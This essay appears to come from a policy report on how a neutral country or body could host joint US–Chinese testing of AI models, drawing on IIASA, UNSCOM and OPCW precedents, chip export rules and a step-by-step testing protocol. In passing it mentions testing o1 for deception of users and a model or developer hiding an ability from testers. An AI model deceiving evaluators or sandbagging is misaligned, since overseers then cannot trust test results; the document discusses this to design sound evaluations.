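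CERN, the physics laboratory on the Swiss–French border, is the obvious model for a neutral scientific site. American and Soviet physicists both worked there during the Cold War, and its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. But CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. A Chinese official might reasonably worry that a testing centre in Geneva would cut ties with China during a crisis over Taiwan.

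Switzerland's worst case involved a company, the cipher machine maker Crypto AG. In 2020 the Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged the machines it sold to governments around the world. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. Many buyers had presumably trusted the company partly because it was Swiss.

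United Nations bodies have the advantage that both powers are members. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel summarises existing research and has no testers. Giving it a mandate to test models would need wide agreement, and a body run by nearly 200 states would have trouble keeping a model's answers secret.

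The UN Special Commission, which oversaw Iraq's disarmament in the 1990s, relied on experts lent by governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. A neutral host of AI tests could also either borrow experts from governments or employ its own, and borrowed experts would be much easier to find.

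### Private evaluators

Private evaluators have the most direct experience, because developers already let them test unreleased models. METR, then under an earlier name, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Apollo Research, a British group, examined o1 before its launch for signs that it would deceive its users. In the Google trials, AVERI's testers read a commercial model's answers without seeing its weights.

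A Chinese company might admit such a group more readily than it would admit CAISI, whose job includes assessing adversaries. But the best-known evaluators are American or British and must obey their own governments' laws. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose staff helped write the 2026 Singapore Consensus, would raise the same concern in Washington. A Chinese group and an American or British one could each watch the other run the tests, but people from both sides would again see the answers.

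Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its 2025 report on GPT-5. That may be a reasonable condition for seeing confidential material, but a rival government reading the report would wonder what OpenAI had asked METR to leave out. A neutral host would therefore need the right to publish the agreed results without the developer's permission.

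### The institute near Vienna

The closest precedent for a standing neutral body is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna. President Lyndon Johnson proposed it in 1966 as a bridge between the blocs. Representatives of the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed its charter on 4 October 1972, according to Vindobona's *Cold War Founded Research Institute Near Vienna Continues to Address Global Challenges* (2022). Its researchers built models of shared problems such as energy supply and pollution. McDonald reconstructed its history, mainly from American documents, in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998).

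The two sides argued about the site for years. Moscow wanted Vienna, which was neutral, close and cheap. The Americans preferred London or Paris because the researchers they hoped to recruit ranked Vienna very low. Austria won partly because it offered tax and customs privileges that France could match only through a treaty between governments. The United States and West Germany would not sign such a treaty because East Germany was to be a member. An AI testing centre in a neutral city such as Geneva would face the same trade-off between neutrality and talent, because few people who can test the strongest models live there.

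The founders balanced power carefully. They planned a $3 million budget, with each superpower paying a third. By an oral agreement the Soviets chose the council's chairman and the Americans chose the director, and the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto. Some of these arrangements were clumsy. Howard Raiffa, the first director, needed a Soviet deputy's signature on every cheque, and the deputy was often in Moscow. Raiffa got round the rule with a discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation. That kind of delay would be unworkable for a testing centre with a few weeks to examine a model before its launch.

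IIASA had two defences against spies. The director hired the staff, which made it harder for governments to place their own people, and the institute did no secret research, so there were no secrets to steal. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He also tolerated staff with likely intelligence ties, which dismayed American officials. McDonald thought the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly watching their own countrymen.

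IIASA's openness did not prevent accusations of spying. In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* alleged that the Soviet official in charge of the institute's external relations had taken part in espionage related to North Sea oil. He denied it but resigned immediately, saying that even an allegation could do damage.

By then the Reagan administration was already turning against the institute. In the memo *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (October 1981), the director of the National Science Foundation told the secretary of state that the agency would stop paying because of "budget stringencies and other priorities". The memo also refers to a classified White House memorandum on withdrawal, dated three weeks earlier. The administration later added national security to its reasons, and in 1982 the president's science adviser complained of "Soviet abuse of the Institute" alongside martial law in Poland.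 Congress had found it unclear whether the facts supported a security concern. Donella Meadows, a critic of the decision, wrote that politics had never overridden science at IIASA until Reagan took office. It's hard to tell how much the spying fears mattered, since the administration had other reasons to leave.

IIASA survived the loss of US government support because its members were scientific organisations and there were more than two of them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US seat in January 1983 and raised $1.15 million that year, 57% of the dues. The Soviet Union nearly left as well, until IIASA's supporters persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, that it should stay. The US government began to restore its support in 1989, after an interagency meeting found no remaining security reason to stay away.

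In 2025 the Austrian newspaper Der Standard accused an IIASA researcher of having links with a Russian fund under EU sanctions, according to TRT World's *Austria faces fresh Russian espionage claims after government promises law change* (2025). He denied involvement, and the institute's inquiry found no evidence of wrongdoing. TRT World noted that Austria has difficulty prosecuting spying that does not harm Austria itself. The government would have to change the law before hosting a testing centre, because the centre would hold American and Chinese secrets. Swiss law already makes it a crime for one foreign state to run military espionage against another from Swiss soil.

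### Spies would follow the secrets

A host can share IIASA's best protection, having nothing worth stealing, only if it sticks to comparing testing methods or running published tests. A host that holds answers from an unreleased model would be closer to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors handle evidence that governments care about. Russia was a member of that organisation, yet in April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch government said they had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the organisation.

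A neutral host of AI tests might be an even better target for spies, because one break-in could expose both sides' questions and answers. The host would also have fewer security staff and less money than a large developer. It can make a break-in less valuable by storing less data and deleting it sooner, which costs less than trying to match an AI company's security.

### The American chip rule

Small states also depend on others for the chips that run AI models. The Soviets raised a similar problem during the IIASA negotiations in 1970, when they hinted that the centre might need an exemption from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and Moscow dropped it. A small state hosting AI tests could not set aside the question of access to chips so easily.

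In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule restricts remote computing anywhere in the world and, separately, shipments to particular countries, including Singapore.

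The remote-computing restriction applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An eight-chip machine, enough for many models, would use about 1% of the allowance.

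A small test would therefore rarely cross the threshold by itself. But the count covers everything the data centre provides to such customers, and it combines linked sites. If a host rented space from a company with many Chinese clients, that company could need a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction covers access through an intermediary, so putting a Singaporean institute between the Chinese testers and the chips would not help. The restriction can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for this purpose.

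The restriction on shipments would cause Singapore more trouble. Advanced chips now need a US licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the official summary mentions no minimum quantity. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. Singapore's institute would need a licence to import even one machine with these chips for testing, while an American cloud company could install the same machine in Singapore without one. If the institute rented the machine instead, the American company could shut down the test.

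Washington can also punish a host country. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system among the possible consequences. The day after the bureau filed the rule, Singapore's ministries said they were studying it and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). A government in that position would hesitate to let Chinese testers use local data centres, even for a test well under the threshold.

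Hosting the tests in Geneva would be easier, since Switzerland is not among the five countries, though the commerce secretary can add others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates, another conceivable host, has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved organisations.

None of this makes a Chinese tester's question to a model an export, because the rule controls chips and how their owners use them. The bureau's authority to do even that is open to dispute. It had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had backed a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

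The rule even removes an obstacle to sending a model abroad, a control on the weights of advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced this control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it.

Orders about a single model are a greater danger to a neutral host. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred access by foreign nationals wherever they were. Most of a neutral host's staff would be foreign nationals, so a test in Geneva or Singapore would have stopped the day of the order. Companies might also have had to block indirect use, such as software that passes questions to a restricted model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

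An exemption from the chip rule for a neutral host is conceivable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so the officials who would negotiate a neutral host have a say in the rules that could obstruct it.

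### A host that holds no weights

Suppose a neutral host tests one American and one Chinese model, neither of which leaves its developer's servers. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. Each government gives the host 200 questions. The host writes another 200 and shuffles all 600 together without labels.
2. Each developer opens a private connection to its model. The host's staff send every question ten times from ordinary computers.
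3. The host removes the models' names from the answers and gives them to two separate teams of markers, with some answers of known quality mixed in. Chemical weapons inspectors check their laboratories in much the same way, with coded samples and controls.
4. On an agreed day the host publishes the agreed totals. It privately tells each developer about its own model's worst failures.
5. After 30 days it deletes the transcripts, unless someone disputes a score.

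This arrangement addresses several of the dangers. The weights stay with the developers, and no rival's staff or software enters their premises. Neither government gets answers it could use for distillation, and neither can quietly bury a bad result. Because the developers run the models, the host needs no advanced chips and the November rule would hardly affect it. That weakens Geneva's legal advantage and makes Singapore's experience with both countries' researchers matter more.

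In this arrangement the host's staff read the answers, so the testers can adapt as they go, which a sealed machine would not allow. The quality of the test would depend heavily on those staff, who would have to be good at elicitation without much help from either government.

Deleting transcripts after each round limits what a thief could steal. Testing two models on 600 questions, with ten attempts at each, produces 12,000 transcripts a round. With four well-spaced rounds a year, the host would never hold more than that, but if it kept everything it would have 240,000 after five years. The drawback is that nobody could go back to an old test to check whether a model had been hiding an ability.

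Shuffling protects the questions less well. The developers can't see who wrote each one, but a question about equipment found only on the American grid reveals which government wrote it. The developers could also train later models on the questions, so the host would need new ones each round. With four rounds a year, each government would have to write 800 a year. That may be practical for general hacking problems, but hardly for biology questions that take specialists months to write, and governments would leave out anything they considered secret.

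Even with a neutral host, each side learns from the published scores how strong the other's model is, although the governments agree in advance on what to reveal. A developer might also connect a weaker model than its best. The host could repeat some questions once the model went on sale and look for a suspicious jump in scores, but it could not do this for a model that the developer never released.

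Before the first test, the developers would have to consent, and the Commerce Department would have to promise in writing not to order the host's staff cut off without notice. The host country would also have to protect the transcripts by law from its own police and intelligence service, much as governments grant immunity to the archives of international organisations. Members from several countries should share the cost, so that the host could survive the departure of either power, as IIASA did. The host's director should hire the testers directly and accept none on loan.

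The two governments would also have to decide who hears first about a serious finding. If the host discovers a way to make a model design a pathogen, telling the developer first gives it time to fix the fault, but the other government might see even a two-week delay as concealment. Telling both governments at once would give a rival a working method before the developer could block it. A reasonable compromise is to tell the developer everything immediately, and to tell both governments only that a serious fault exists and when the host expects a fix.
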